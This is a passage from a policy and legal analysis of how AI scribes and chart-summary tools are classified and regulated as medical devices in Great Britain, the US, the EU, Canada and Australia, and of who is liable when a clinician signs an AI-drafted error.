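- contracts that set out what the manufacturer and the healthcare provider must each do to control risks

The last of these partly addresses the College's concern about responsibility. The Commission said that clearer contracts could keep frontline staff from "carrying the full weight" of responsibility once a tool is in use. For example, a contract could require a scribe company to report changes to its model and the hospital to check a sample of notes after each change.

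The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Acceptance does not change the rules by itself. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the MHRA promised draft guidance by December 2026 on how manufacturers should manage changes to AI devices, and will work with developers on ways to monitor devices after release. In 2027 the MHRA will also consult on which AI products count as devices and how to classify them.

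That consultation matters most for ordinary scribes, because continuous monitoring, staged authorisation and public incident data are all meant for medical devices. A product that only summarises would not be subject to them unless the definition changes. Patients harmed by a summary that leaves out an allergy are unlikely to care whether the software had a medical purpose. In workshops for the Commission, 78 members of the public made accuracy their top priority for regulating AI.

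### The four criteria in US law

US law exempts some software that helps clinicians make decisions. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, a software function of this kind is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
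3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, explains how it applies these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that is not legally binding. The FDA issued this version on 29 January to replace one from earlier that month, with minor corrections.

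One of the FDA's examples is close to a clinical summary. A radiologist records the findings from a scan, and software drafts a summary for the report that includes a specific diagnosis. A single diagnosis would normally fail the third criterion, because the software would be giving one answer instead of options. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The radiologist should still review, revise and finalise the draft.

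This leniency does not apply if the software analyses the scan itself, or if the diagnosis rests on information that no one can trace to well-understood and accepted sources. The FDA has said only that it does not intend to act, which gives manufacturers less security than an exemption in law. The AHA, which represents American hospitals, has asked the FDA to make the policy on single recommendations permanent.

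### Independent review and automation bias

The FDA recommends that software makers meet the fourth criterion by stating in plain language who the product is for, which patient information it uses, and how they developed and tested it. It also recommends that the output identify missing or unexpected data. In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests treatments for kidney failure, shows how the patient's details match the guidelines, and indicates whether any expected information is missing from the record.

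The FDA also considers whether the clinician has time for this review. According to its guidance, automation bias can lead a clinician to follow bad advice or to fail to act because the software gave no prompt, and this bias is stronger when a decision is urgent. Software for urgent decisions therefore can't meet the fourth criterion, so a tool that raises an alarm about possible sepsis is a device even if it shows the basis for the alarm.

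The FDA is more realistic about review than the MHRA in one respect, because it considers whether the clinician has the information and the time to check. But its test is whether a product makes independent review possible, and a doctor who can review a recommendation may still not do so. In the study by Verma and colleagues, for example, physicians could open the record but usually relied on the AI summary alone.

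Great Britain and the United States can also classify the same feature differently. If a scribe offers three possible diagnoses and explains which symptoms support each, that feature makes it a medical device in Great Britain. In the United States, it might not be one, provided the feature uses only medical information, is not for emergencies and lets the doctor review the basis for its suggestions.

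### What remains unsettled for chart summaries

None of the FDA's examples involves AI that condenses a long record into a chart summary. The FDA lists patient summaries, "e.g., discharge papers", among the outputs that can meet the third criterion, but the software it describes either recommends checks before discharge or gathers possible care instructions, medicines and follow-up for a clinician to assemble. The radiology example is also only a loose match, because a radiologist who edits a draft wrote the findings it came from, while someone reading a chart summary may never have seen the notes.

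It is also unclear what counts as the basis of a summary, since links to the source notes don't show what was omitted. The FDA says recommendations should rest on inputs that "do not omit material information". Epic's tool at Mount Sinai used only a small share of the available notes. Whether such a tool meets this standard could depend on which notes it left out, and a doctor can't tell that from the summary. A list of unused documents would help, but it would not show which facts were left out from the documents the software did use.

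Urgency raises another difficulty, because a family doctor preparing for tomorrow's clinic and an emergency physician with an unconscious patient may use the same chart summary. The FDA's test concerns the task the manufacturer intends the software to do. A manufacturer could call its product a general aid to reading records, and emergency departments could still use a summary when nobody has time to check it.

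The first criterion could also make some summary tools medical devices. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but a series of readings from a continuous monitor is a pattern. The FDA treats software as a device if it analyses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings from the record to warn that a patient is deteriorating. A summary tool might use the same readings to write "oxygen levels worsened overnight". It would raise no alarm, but it would have interpreted a series of measurements. Copying the sentence from a nurse's note would be safer legally, because the nurse would have done the interpreting.

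The FDA may address some of these questions in its work on generative AI. Its discussion paper proposes assessing a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, supports the idea but does not want it applied to software that is not legally a device. A chart summary tool would score low on independence but could score high on harm, since leaving out an allergy can injure a patient. The assessment would apply only if the FDA first decided that the tool was a device.

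### Transparency rules and the Texas cases

Other US federal rules can apply whether or not a product is a medical device. Since January 2025, one has required makers of certified record systems to give users details of the predictive decision tools they supply, such as how the tools were developed and tested. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing this requirement, so a hospital would be wise to ask for the information in its contract instead of relying on the rule.

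A Texas law in force since September 2025 requires practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes to tell patients they use it and to review the records it creates, following standards from the state's medical board. Skipping the review now breaks the law as well as professional standards, but the requirement doesn't make reviewers better at noticing errors. Because the law refers to diagnostic purposes, it is somewhat unclear whether it covers an AI scribe that only takes notes.

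Texas has also used consumer protection law to challenge claims about an AI tool's accuracy. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarised patients' conditions and treatment. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals. In a settlement announced in September 2024, Pieces agreed that if it advertised such a measure, it would define the measure and explain how it was calculated. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no fine.

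A rate that low is very hard to establish. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb for rare errors, a company would need about 300,000 independent cases with no severe hallucinations to show with 95% confidence that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. Someone would also have to check every case well enough to recognise a severe hallucination. The figure also means little to buyers unless they know what "severe" covers and whether the company counted sentences or summaries. The settlement dealt with this problem directly, and nobody had to decide whether the software was a medical device.

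### The EU, Canada and Australia

EU rules also start from the manufacturer's intended purpose, but they put more software into the higher risk classes. Under the EU's device regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa or above, so an independent body has to certify it. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, treats AI devices that need this certification as high-risk and adds further duties. EU device rules also apply in Northern Ireland, as the MHRA notes, so a product that its manufacturer can register as class I in Great Britain may need outside certification there.

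Canada's approach resembles that of the United States. Health Canada excludes some decision-support software for professionals from its medical device rules, provided the software does not analyse images or signals or replace clinical judgement. Provincial licensing bodies hold doctors responsible for their records. Ontario's approved list of scribes is a purchasing arrangement, so being on it does not mean Health Canada has assessed a product as a device.

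In Australia, a scribe that only records what the clinician and patient said is not a medical device, but one that generates a diagnosis or treatment the clinician did not mention can be. This rule fits the idea of faithfulness better than one based on advertising, because it depends on whether the output goes beyond the source. It does not cover omissions, so a scribe that drops every drug allergy could remain outside the device rules.

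### Who is liable for a signed error

Suppose a scribe leaves a penicillin allergy out of a letter, a GP signs it, and another doctor prescribes penicillin to the patient, who has a severe reaction. In Great Britain, the patient's most obvious claim is against the GP or the practice for negligence. The patient would have to show that the GP took less care than a reasonable doctor would, and that this caused the injury. The second doctor could also be liable for not asking about allergies.

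The GP still has this duty when the software makes the error. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, says that clinicians who use AI in care owe patients a duty of care regardless of product liability. Its indemnity schemes cover negligence claims involving AI, subject to their usual terms. Pulse Today's *GP liability warning as health secretary pushes use of AI in NHS* reports that NHS England has warned GP practices they "may still be liable" for claims arising from AI. The law firm Mills & Reeve says that clinicians are accountable for the accuracy of the record.

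The GP is not automatically negligent if she signs a letter containing an error. She might have a defence if she checked the letter with reasonable care and missed a subtle mistake. An omitted allergy would be harder to excuse than an altered date, because any doctor would know to check for allergies. Courts will have to decide how much checking is reasonable when a doctor signs 20 AI drafts a day.

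The patient could also sue the manufacturer. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes manufacturers liable for defective products unless a defence applies. But lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers software supplied without a physical product, and a scribe company could argue that its instructions told clinicians to check every draft. Classifying the tool as a medical device would not settle either question, but it would require the manufacturer to monitor the product and report problems. Its records of this work could help a patient prove that the company knew about a fault.

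If a hospital pays for an error that the software caused, its contract with the vendor may determine whether it can recover the money. NHS Resolution warns that organisations that agree to carry this risk could take on additional liability. A hospital that signs a vendor's standard terms without reading them closely could pay for a fault it could not have corrected.

Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, thinks the law should do more to move responsibility towards whoever can best control the risk. It welcomed the National Commission's warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink", absorbing the blame when AI goes wrong, but was disappointed that the Commission made no specific recommendation on product liability law. The argument for moving responsibility is stronger for errors that a clinician has no realistic way to find, such as a test result that the software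 never retrieved, than for a wrong drug name in a letter that the doctor dictated an hour earlier.

A chart summary may have no signature, but the doctor who acts on it still owes the patient a duty of care. A claim could therefore depend on whether a reasonable doctor would have opened the full record. If the hospital bought the tool so that doctors no longer have to read the full record, the doctor could fairly answer that her employer had told her to rely on the summary. That would strengthen a claim against the hospital.
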